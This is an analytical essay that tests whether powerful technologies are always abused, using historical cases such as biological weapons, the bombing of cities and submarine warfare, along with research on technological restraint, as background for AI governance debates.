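# Are powerful technologies always abused? Testing the claim against the historical record

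## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People often argue that somebody will use the next powerful technology to do harm because that happened with earlier ones. Smiths made swords as well as ploughs, and armies were dropping bombs from aircraft within a decade of the first powered flight. This report calls the argument "the inductive claim" because it reasons from past cases to the next one. It has a long history in debates over biological weapons, and it now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it is true matters for policy. If no restriction on a useful technology ever lasts, treaties are wasted effort and governments should put the money into defences. If some restrictions do last, it is worth finding out which ones and why.

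A much-quoted version of the claim comes from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who worked on chemical and biological arms control for more than four decades. In 2000 he gave a talk, published as *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 2001), to Pugwash, an international body of scientists concerned with war. He said that people had intensively exploited six major technologies for hostile as well as peaceful purposes: metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy. He then asked whether this must also happen with biotechnology.

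Meselson meant it as a real question, but he took Commander Stephen Rose to be assuming that the answer was yes. *The Coming Explosion of Silent Weapons* (Rose, 1989) had reported analysts' warnings that germs and toxins, once dismissed as crude and uncontrollable, might become flexible weapons more dangerous than nuclear arms. Meselson gave reasons to doubt that the answer was yes. Biological weapons had been within reach for decades, yet the only use he could find was by the Japanese army in Manchuria, more than half a century earlier. Armies used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War but seldom in the hundreds of conflicts that followed. He observed that humans seem to venerate weapons that cut or blast and to revile those that work by disease and poison. He concluded that it might be possible to "reverse the usual course of things".

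Some later writers repeated Meselson's list of technologies but left out his question about whether biotechnology would go the same way. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote in *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2006) that "Every major new technology has been used for hostile purposes", with an endnote to Meselson. Further on, the committee wrote that history seems to make malevolent use "the rule, not the exception", and quoted his six technologies without the sentence that follows them. Meselson had stated the premise about the past just as flatly, but he had expressed doubt about extending it to biotechnology. When John Rezek, managing editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, interviewed Meselson some years later, he treated the premise as settled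 and asked whether biotechnology would inevitably go the same way. Meselson called that "a great challenge". He expected no state to use biological weapons in the near term, but saw serious danger in the longer run.

Meselson also changed his own wording. His 1999 text of *The Problem of Biological Weapons* already has "every major technology" and "intensively exploited". *Bioterror* (2002) has "virtually every" instead of "every" and omits "intensively". These changes affect what would count as evidence against the sentence, though they look like minor edits.

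### The terms

*Abuse* means the deliberate use of a technology to do serious harm. Members of a religious cult committed abuse in 1984 when they put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made some 750 people ill. An accident doesn't count, even at a military plant such as the one at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, where anthrax spores escaped in 1979 and killed more than sixty people.

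The definition leaves out weapons that nobody fires. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council counted even the development or production of a biological weapon as malevolent use. Nuclear energy is on Meselson's list, and states have built tens of thousands of warheads but exploded only two over cities. Whether nuclear energy has been "intensively exploited" for hostile purposes therefore depends on whether building weapons counts.

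*Restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a technology, made by someone who could. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the German law blog Verfassungsblog, defines it similarly, as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A country with no laboratories shows no restraint by having no germ weapons, because it couldn't make them. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, describes a German club of rocket enthusiasts who dreamed of space travel. In 1932, short of money, the club demonstrated a rocket to the army, which offered it a contract. The club showed restraint by refusing the contract after a tumultuous debate. The army then hired away several of the club's most talented members, starting with Wernher von Braun, and by 1944 V-2 rockets were falling on London.

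*Durable restraint* must have lasted decades and survived changes of government, crises or wars. For example, the US renounced biological weapons in 1969, and that policy outlasted both Richard Nixon's presidency and the Cold War.

A *dual-use* technology has peaceful and harmful uses that rest on the same knowledge or equipment. During the Second World War, the United States built a plant in Indiana with twelve 20,000-gallon fermentors to make anthrax and fill bombs with it. The war ended before the plant made any anthrax, and a drug company took it over to make antibiotics.

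In statistics, a *base rate* is the share of past cases in a defined group that turned out a given way. On Meselson's account, the base rate of hostile exploitation among major technologies is six out of six. The *reference class* is the group chosen for the count. A new laboratory method for altering viruses could be compared with "major technologies", where the six-out-of-six record looks ominous, or with "ways of using disease as a weapon", where, as Meselson pointed out, the record is mostly one of disuse. Both comparisons are legitimate, and calculating the base rates doesn't determine which one to use.

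### Three versions of the claim

"Powerful technologies are always abused" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

- **The weak version:** someone deliberately uses every powerful technology to do serious harm at least once. A single powerful technology that nobody has ever abused would refute it.
- **The strong version:** people use every powerful technology heavily and repeatedly to do harm. One powerful technology with only light or occasional abuse would be enough to refute this.
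- **The no-restraint version:** no restriction on a useful technology lasts. One restriction that does last would refute it, provided the technology really was useful.

The strong version implies the weak one. The no-restraint version is separate, because the same technology can be heavily abused at one time and lastingly restrained at another. Chemical weapons come close to this, since armies used them massively and then mostly stopped. A technology might also never be abused, even without restrictions, because nobody saw anything to gain from abusing it.

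Dynamite satisfies the weak version of the claim, since both sides used it in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and someone threw a dynamite bomb in Chicago's Haymarket in 1886. But dynomight also notes that people used dynamite overwhelmingly for construction and mining. Anyone defending the strong version has to explain why that doesn't count against it.

All three are universal statements, so one good counterexample refutes any of them. But someone who gives up "always" can fall back on "nearly always", much as Meselson did with "virtually every", and a forecast based on "nearly always" is almost as gloomy. The base rate therefore matters even after the universal claim has failed, because one exception in a hundred and one in two both refute "always" but should leave a policymaker with very different expectations.

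The weak version is probably the easiest to defend, and it is the least informative. The harm to expect from a technology is roughly the number of abuses multiplied by the average harm each one does. The weak version requires only that there be at least one abuse and that the harm be serious. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council listed seven authenticated episodes of biological warfare or terrorism against people between 1940 and 2004. In one, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax and other agents around Tokyo, with no discernible effect. In another, the anthrax letters of 2001, 22 people fell ill and five died. Those deaths are enough to make the weak version true of biological weapons. Yet Meselson called the letters "minuscule" compared with the preparations the United States and the Soviet Union had once made for germ warfare across whole continents. The weak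 version would be just as true if those preparations had led to war.

The weak version, that powerful technologies are always abused at least once, tells people what they need to know only when a single abuse could be catastrophic. Meselson worried about something like this, because biotechnology could put the means of mass destruction into many people's hands. But the alarm in that case comes from a judgement about how bad the worst use could be, and the historical record of abuse adds little to it.

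### Choices that decide the answer before any counting

Anyone testing these versions has to decide what counts as powerful, what counts as one technology, and how long restraint must last. Each choice can determine the result in advance.

Meselson didn't say what makes a technology "major", and most people who repeat his list don't either. This risks making the claim circular, because the technologies that come to mind first are often the ones that decided wars, and a list of those will always show abuse. A fair test has to measure power by something other than harm done, such as economic value or the number of lives a technology changes. By that standard vaccination surely belongs beside aviation, and it is hard to name anyone who has used vaccination intensively to do harm. But if the standard is loose enough to include the zip fastener, the inductive claim fails at once, and we learn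 nothing about AI from its failure.

The unit of counting matters even more. One can count whole technologies, such as biotechnology, or single applications, such as the anthrax bomb. A broader unit contains more uses, so it is more likely that at least one of them is hostile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a technology has twenty harmful applications, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of abuse. The chance that someone abuses at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, although on average eighteen of the twenty would go unabused. From the same history, a person counting technologies would report near-certain abuse, while a person counting applications would report that restraint or indifference usually prevails. Dynamite is again an example, since a count of "explosives" includes the artillery of two world wars and a count of "dynamite" does not.

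Arms-control lawyers have mostly focused on the purpose for which a technology is used. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may keep germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that peaceful work justifies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the same structure. Meselson explains that this "General Purpose Criterion" lets legitimate research continue and keeps the treaties from going out of date as the science changes. The treaties never required states to give up biotechnology or chemistry, so they should not be expected to show that states did.

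Narrow units also cause problems, because anyone who divides technologies finely enough can find restraint everywhere. Before 1969 the US Air Force gave up its plans for anthrax as a lethal weapon, partly because planners could not work out how many bombs they would need, and turned instead to the bacterium that causes tularemia. This decision counts as abandoning a weapon if the unit is anthrax bombs, but as an upgrade if the unit is biological weapons.

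The test also has to specify how long restraint must last. If it must last forever, no case can ever pass, and the no-restraint version becomes impossible to refute. If five quiet years are enough, every lull between wars is a success. "Decades" is a compromise, and the requirement that restraint survive a crisis, a war or a new government is probably more important, since thirty years in which nobody wanted the weapon prove little. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether restraint has lasted. Someone counting treaty members in 1985 would have counted the Soviet Union as a success for the Biological Weapons Convention, although its scientists were secretly preparing to make anthrax bombs.

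The same discipline should apply to people who predict abuse. The Academies' committee cited a US National Intelligence Council forecast that a bioterrorist attack would probably happen by 2020, which readers could check in 2021. The committee also wrote that "sooner or later" one should expect "bio-hackers", amateurs making mischief with germs as others do with computer viruses. That prediction can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

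### What the disagreement is about

Once the terms are fixed, people who argue over the inductive claim disagree on four questions. One is how often restraint has held. A Verfassungsblog post argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising array of promising technologies, even when many at the time thought them inevitable. Neither a list of such cases nor Meselson's list gives a base rate, because nobody picked the cases at random.

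Another question is whether restraint held against real temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* sets a demanding standard. It looks for cases in which an actor could expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms to others. The US renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 may not qualify, because it looks more like prudence than sacrifice. By Meselson's account, officials concluded that the programme was pioneering something other countries could copy, and so creating new threats to the United States with no compensating benefit.

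People also disagree about whether restraint, where it held, came from disgust, law, fear of retaliation, or the weapon's uselessness. The answer determines whether anyone could bring about the same restraint on purpose.

They also disagree about whether AI resembles those cases at all. AI Impacts collects its examples to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development, and the Verfassungsblog essay uses its own examples to draw lessons for AI. Both depend on a similarity between AI and the older technologies that nobody has yet demonstrated.

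## The case that every powerful technology is abused

Meselson's six examples don't by themselves explain why the next technology should also be abused. The best defence of the inductive claim adds an explanation, which is that nobody can have the useful techniques without the harmful ones, and nobody has the power to stop everyone who would gain from the harmful ones. If that is right, the next technology will be abused too, and it hardly matters whether Meselson chose his examples fairly.

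### Von Neumann's argument

The classic statement of this case is *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought that industrial countries had absorbed the strains of new technology since the mid-eighteenth century by spreading over more territory, but that its effects now extended across the whole earth, leaving no more room. He called suppressing the technologies that looked worst a "pseudosolution" and gave four reasons.

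Von Neumann's first argument is that nobody can keep useful techniques apart from harmful ones. Nuclear weapons are an extreme member of a family that includes power reactors, and the knowledge needed to improve a climate could also be used for climatic warfare. His evidence was official secrecy, which had kept military science separate from open science for perhaps five years at a time. Keeping a weapon secret for five years can be worthwhile, but a five-year ban is worth much less because the separation has to last. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to fail within about ten years.

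Second, a country can gain a military advantage by breaking the ban. Any country that keeps the peaceful technique is always close to having the military one, and this "puts a competitive premium on infringement". The advantage presumably grows as more of its rivals obey the ban and actually disarm.

A ban would therefore have to hold everywhere, and only a worldwide authority could ensure that. But countries willing to set up such a powerful authority would already have settled the quarrels that made the weapons dangerous. Von Neumann concluded that such an authority could not solve the problem and would only be a sign that it had been solved.

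His last reason, which he thought the most important, was cultural. Forbidding invention goes against the outlook of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened. Even the recent wars had not disillusioned people enough to accept one. Industrial life had recovered, perhaps most strongly in the worst-hit areas.

These reasons count for more against banning a technology than against banning one use of it. A ban on a purpose, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, doesn't require separating safe subjects from dangerous ones or stopping invention. Countries can still gain an advantage by cheating, but a world authority is probably not the only way to offset it. Countries can also watch each other and answer a breach in kind. Under this *reciprocity*, each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth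 (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards. They concluded that fear of reprisal is what restrains armies in the heat of war, and that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference.

Von Neumann wrote of climate control that once such possibilities became actual, "they will be exploited". He still put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". In the same essay he suggested that energy might become free within a few decades, so his forecasts deserve some caution.

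### From "someone will develop it" to "someone will abuse it"

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more sweeping idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A capability here is something people become able to do, such as flying, regardless of which machine they use.

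The reasoning is that neglected work gets easier. Even if nobody funds a line of research for a century, instruments and general understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough to finish the job, or until people reach the same capability by another route. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development*, "If something is doable, eventually somebody will do it." He mentions Charles Babbage, who imagined a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of his device by 1991, long after electronic computers had made it unnecessary.

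The conjecture applies only if development doesn't cease, so a permanent collapse of science would leave it untested. It could be false even if science continues. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second possibility, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that no such ban can succeed is assuming the conclusion. Bostrom allows that a reader might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

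Even if the conjecture is true, it is only about what people will be able to do. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all". States have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, for example, but have exploded only two over cities. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it can't be used to predict whether a capability will arrive in ten years or ten thousand. To show that a technology will be abused as well as developed, the argument needs a further premise about the people who will have it.

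### Many actors with small chances

Bostrom supplied that premise ten years later in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. They might act from hatred, from delusion, or just to see what would happen. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, hundreds of individuals would probably each destroy a city. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have such bombs.

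The arithmetic is short. Suppose N actors each have a chance p of abusing a technology in any one year, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. One actor gets through one year without abuse with probability 1 − p. Over T years there are N × T of these actor-years, and every one of them has to pass quietly. So the chance of at least one abuse is:

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If p = 0.001, each actor commits an abuse once every thousand years on average. Over T = 50 years, five actors make 250 actor-years, and the chance of at least one abuse is about 22 percent. With 200 actors, there are 10,000 actor-years and the chance is more than 99.9 percent. The chance is higher only because there are more actors, since each actor is equally likely to commit an abuse in either group.

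Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to technologies that could end civilisation. As a stand-in for the number of people who might be able to exploit some future genetic technique, he used the roughly 180,000 people who had each published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, half of all civilisations in that position would be gone within 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). With 2,755 actors and the same chance, the figure is 251 years.

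These numbers aren't forecasts, because the one-in-a-million chance is a supposition and nobody has yet described the technique. Having published five papers is also a lenient test of who could make and deliver such a weapon. But the calculation does show that the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by N × p, so if a technology becomes available to a hundred times more people, each must be a hundred times less likely to misuse it for the risk to stay the same.

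The assumption that actors choose independently matters at least as much as the numbers. A norm or a credible threat of retaliation lowers every actor's p at once, and a world war can raise it. Suppose there is an even chance that a strong norm takes hold among the 200 actors for the whole fifty years. If it does, each has a yearly p of 0.00001, and if it doesn't, each has a p of 0.00199. The average is still 0.001. But the chance of at least one abuse is just under 10 percent if the norm takes hold and almost 100 percent if it doesn't, so the overall chance drops from more than 99.9 percent to about 55 percent.

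The average number of abuses, however, is ten in both versions, because about twenty abuses now occur when the norm fails. Linking the actors' choices makes a clean record much more likely, which counts against the weak version of the claim, but when restraint fails, it tends to fail for everybody together. To reduce the expected harm, a norm also has to lower the average p.

Norms and threats also don't deter everyone. Bostrom points out that deterrence does little against people who don't mind getting caught, and that after one attack the idea would occur to people everywhere. Sotos adds that if a single capable actor is determined to end civilisation, it doesn't matter how well everyone else behaves. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, since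 nobody knows how few people it would take to do it.

For technologies that only states can use, N is small, so the outcome depends almost entirely on p. Bostrom thinks making even a few powerful states more peaceable could help a great deal with these technologies. The historical question is then how well a few states keep to restrictions under pressure, and in two cases from the first half of the twentieth century they did so badly.

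### The bombing of cities

The Hague rules of 1907 banned armies from bombarding undefended towns. In the opening weeks of the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Soon all sides were bombing cities. German raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people, which was few by the standards of that war, but the raids left a lasting fear of what a bigger air force could do.

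Between the wars, governments tried again to restrict bombing. In 1923 negotiators drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians but allowed attacks on military targets. If airmen could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they were not allowed to attack it. Near the front line they could still attack if the target seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians. States never formally adopted these rules, but in 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians.

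Scharre and Lamberth trace what happened next:

- In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Poland heavily, arguing that Warsaw had defences and so was not an "undefended" city. Poland could barely hit back, and managed one air raid on Germany.
- Britain could hit back, and there Germany was careful. Hitler forbade air attacks even on the British navy unless the British attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but left targets on land alone.
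- In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, with aircraft so inaccurate that they were in practice bombing the cities.
- Germany replied with small raids. Hitler's orders still limited his air force to military targets, and he kept for himself the decision to launch "terror attacks" in reprisal.
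- On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin. Hitler promised in a speech to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

The Royal Air Force itself estimated that bombing destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than twenty German cities. The Allied bombing campaigns ended with the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

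This fits von Neumann's mechanism only in part. Germany's treatment of Poland fits well, since Germany had something to gain and little to fear. But neither Britain nor Germany decided that it would be better off if both bombed cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restriction's final collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion, with each side believing that it was only retaliating. A defender of the inductive claim can fairly reply that this makes matters worse, because the restriction failed even though both governments wanted it.

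### Submarines and merchant ships

The advantage of breaking the rules is easier to see at sea. By long custom, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning but had to stop a merchant ship and search it. It could sink the merchant ship only in some circumstances, and only after making sure the crew was safe. A submarine could hardly follow these rules for merchant ships. It depended on hiding, and on the surface it was so fragile that a merchant ship could sink it with a gun or by ramming. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

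At the start of the First World War, German submarines mostly kept to the custom anyway. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. After American protests, Germany restricted its attacks that August, then loosened and tightened the limits through 1916. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, it dropped all limits. The United States entered the war in April.

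At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, and the other naval powers refused. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, by Mallison and Mallison, quotes the report of the American advisers there, which said that the United States "would never desire its navy to undertake unlimited submarine warfare". The advisers thought any administration that tried it would fall.

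The powers settled for regulating submarines. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same rules as surface ships. A submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The ship's own lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was close enough to make them safe. When the rest of the treaty lapsed in 1936, a new agreement kept this article in force with no time limit. Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan signed it on 6 November, according to the UK Government's list of parties, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. Germany joined on 23 November and the Soviet Union the following February.

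So every major naval power of the coming war had accepted the rule, but it lasted about six weeks once the war began. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey it, and the German navy had copied its text into the code that captains carried. But Britain armed its merchant ships again and had them report submarines by radio, which could bring warships or aircraft within minutes. Germany made one exception after another, and on 17 October it ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

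The American reversal was quicker still. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Its submarine captains had trained under Article 22, and according to a review of Joel Holwitt's book *Execute Against Japan* (2010), many believed they would be personally liable if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Fenrick's *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* cites Talbott, a historian of the submarine, who wrote that when the authorities hold a weapon that promises to make war more efficient, "they will use it". Talbott argued that the navy had really decided before Pearl Harbor, when it built long-range submarines and planned to strangle Japan's economy.

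After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules, but it did not base his sentence on that, partly because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific. The legal database lagen.nu, in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, lists the 1936 agreement as still in force, with 53 parties.

### Why rules that allowed some uses gave way

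Both restrictions let states keep the weapon and use it against some targets but not others. Scharre and Lamberth think this was the restrictions' main weakness. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, a line so obvious that enemies can both settle on it without talking. A complete ban on gas is such a line, and governments that bombed each other's cities did not use poison gas against each other. A rule that allows bombing factories but not the houses next door is a matter of degree, so each side interprets it to suit itself.

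A rule that bans only some uses of a weapon also leaves it in use. Governments could keep gas in depots under central control, so any use of it would have been deliberate, while bombers were already flying every night on permitted missions, and a lost crew could break the rule by accident. Nobody in London could tell a navigator's mistake from a change of policy. Factories, ports and railway stations stood inside cities, so even attempts to hit permitted targets killed the people the rule was meant to protect.

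The problem with submarines was more basic, because they had to give up their only advantage to obey the rule. Fenrick adds that the rule did little harm to Britain, which could stop enemy trade with surface ships, but greatly disadvantaged any country that relied on submarines. He argues that rules of war work only when they benefit both sides roughly equally. The rule also protected merchant ships, which could exploit this by carrying guns and radioing in positions. Once they did, they were no longer plainly civilian.

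Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on aircraft and submarines as weapons might have done better. They may be right, but states rejected a ban on submarines in 1899, when Russia proposed it, and again in 1921–22. The most damaging point against restraint in these two cases is probably that states refused the simple ban because the weapon was too useful, and the complicated rule they accepted did not survive a war.

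### Remembered technologies

Somebody found the two cases by looking for failures, and the best objection to the inductive claim is that Meselson's list is also a biased sample, because the technologies that come to mind first tend to be the ones that armies used. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have heavily abused 30 out of 100 powerful technologies, and that historians remember nine in ten of those but only one in ten of the rest. Their list will have 27 abused technologies and 7 others, which is a rate of 79 percent, although the true rate is 30 percent. We would need evidence from outside the list to know whether there really are many forgotten cases.

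A defender can reply that the incentives von Neumann described, and the odds that one of many actors will abuse a technology, don't depend on the list. On this view, a technology that nobody has abused just hasn't been abused yet. Bostrom writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," so restraint has to succeed every year to prevent abuse. He thinks luck, rather than any particular care or wisdom, has kept people from inventing something that destroys civilisation. After reviewing bans that worked and bans that didn't, Sandberg observes that "None of the bans have been watertight" and that large groups of people always contain some outliers.

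The reply is persuasive for the technologies that Sandberg calls "lightweight", which small groups can develop cheaply and out of sight. But he accepts that bans can work where the equipment is large, expensive and visible, or where few people want the technology. The word "yet", like the prediction about "bio-hackers", comes with no deadline, so a defender who wants to make a forecast has to specify N, p and T. If some people evade a ban, that supports only the weak version of the claim, that somebody abuses the technology at least once.

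## The case that restraint is common and goes unnoticed

If people have held back many technologies and then forgotten about them, a careful search should find traces. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance who has worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on restraint as part of such a search. In comments on an online forum, he described a list of about 160 candidate cases, in which countries or companies held back on their own, by agreement with others, or because an outsider forced them to. He rated the strength of the restraint in each case, but called the ratings subjective and warned that many cases needed much more study.

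Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his list is as one-sided a sample as Meselson's six technologies. It can provide counterexamples to the claim that powerful technologies are always abused, but it can't show how common restraint is.

### What is on the list

Some of the technologies arrived late and others never arrived. Maas gives six reasons for delay:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
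- Inventors and investors were unsure of the law. For centuries the English neglected mechanised sawmills because many of them wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
- Local tastes ran against the technology, which is how Maas explains the decline of early electric cars.
- A government forbade it, as Japan's Tokugawa shoguns did with firearms for 250 years.
- Officials fought each other. This slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles.
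- Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere.

Restraint requires a decision, so not all of these cases count. Weavers who never thought of the flying shuttle did not decide against it. The shoguns' ban counts, as do most of the technologies that people considered and then gave up. Maas's examples include weather control, which the United States tried in Vietnam and treaties later ended. Four other examples show how much the cases differ.

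"Death dust" is radioactive material that an aircraft or an ordinary bomb scatters over land or troops, with no nuclear explosion. The United States tested such weapons in the Utah desert around 1950. It gave them up, as did Britain and the Soviet Union, although an attempt to agree on a treaty against them failed. All three countries could have made them, so this looks like real restraint. But the temptation seems to have been rather weak, because the most intensely radioactive materials decay in storage and endanger the crews who handle them, and all three countries had nuclear bombs that did far more damage.

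Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It was never built. The radius of a bomb's blast grows only with the cube root of its power, so ten thousand one-megaton bombs, with the same total power, would flatten roughly twenty times as much ground as one of Teller's. A general could have rejected the weapon for that reason alone, without any moral objection to it.

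Project Westford was an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit as an artificial ionosphere that would reflect radio signals if the natural one failed. The Air Force released the needles in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

The United States also refrained from building cruise missiles with nuclear engines. Maas attributes this, along with its restraint over other exotic delivery systems and space-based missile defences, to treaty commitments and worries about risk. American restraint has lasted about sixty years, but it did not bind other countries. In late 2025 Russia tested a missile of this kind and, a week later, a nuclear-powered torpedo, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

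Countries sometimes give up a weapon but keep developing it. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a new book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, who describes a Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment". Under that doctrine, governments kept paying for weapons research while experts argued for arms control. A country that holds back in this way can quickly reverse its decision not to deploy.

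### Why unbuilt technologies leave few traces

Maas thinks his list is probably too short. New weapons and collapsed treaties make a strong impression and get into the history books, while a proposal that a committee turned down gets a footnote at best. Sometimes no clear record survives, or the technology is so absent today that historians have no reason to suspect anyone ever considered it. Even when historians know about a decision, they may misread it because they assume the technology would never have worked.

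The first two of these gaps hide cases of restraint altogether, and the misreading leads people to misclassify known cases. As a result, people underestimate how often restraint happens.

But failures of restraint can also go unnoticed. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its biological weapons programme for years. Records are also missing for thousands of bad ideas that nobody was tempted to pursue. Missing records are a good reason to distrust Meselson's list, but we can't tell from them what a complete list would look like.

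### Three valuable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases for the organization's project on resisted temptations, and Rick Korzekwa summarized them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). None of the cases involves hostile use, so they are evidence about the no-restraint version of the claim, that no restriction on a useful technology lasts, and not about whether people abuse the technologies they have.

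**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, even publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than fifty papers appeared each year.

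Opponents of geoengineering then turned their attention to experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so the reports that guide government funders don't recommend it. Environmental groups lobby against particular tests, working with indigenous groups where they can. After 2010, researchers twice tried to run outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles, but neither had gone ahead by March 2023. Large countries seem unwilling to use geoengineering without such experiments, which opponents resist partly because nobody has shown that the technique is safe.

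The estimate of trillions depends on AI Impacts' judgement that the risks, such as shifts in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, are much smaller than those of continued warming. Anyone who thinks the risks are larger will see the restraint as prudent and not much of a sacrifice.

Nuclear power faced different obstacles in different countries. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) describes how protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s and later formed national organisations. They never defeated nuclear power outright in the United States, but the regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

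A simple estimate of what Americans gave up starts with the roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity they use each year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, they would save $16 billion a year. The switch would also prevent some 20,000 deaths a year, because coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. The $20 saving is the weak point in the estimate, because it assumes that American builders could get their costs down to something like South Korea's.

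Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident that same year. Closing the first half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from dirtier air, while saving $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. Only some countries have shown this restraint. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors.

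In a **vaccine challenge trial**, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not running such trials sooner lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another estimate, that they could have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

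The obstacle to challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, was the ethics boards that must approve research on people. People blame a board much more for approving a trial in which a volunteer dies than for refusing one while thousands die waiting for a vaccine. The boards have not stopped these trials altogether, and researchers ran at least sixty between 1970 and 2018.

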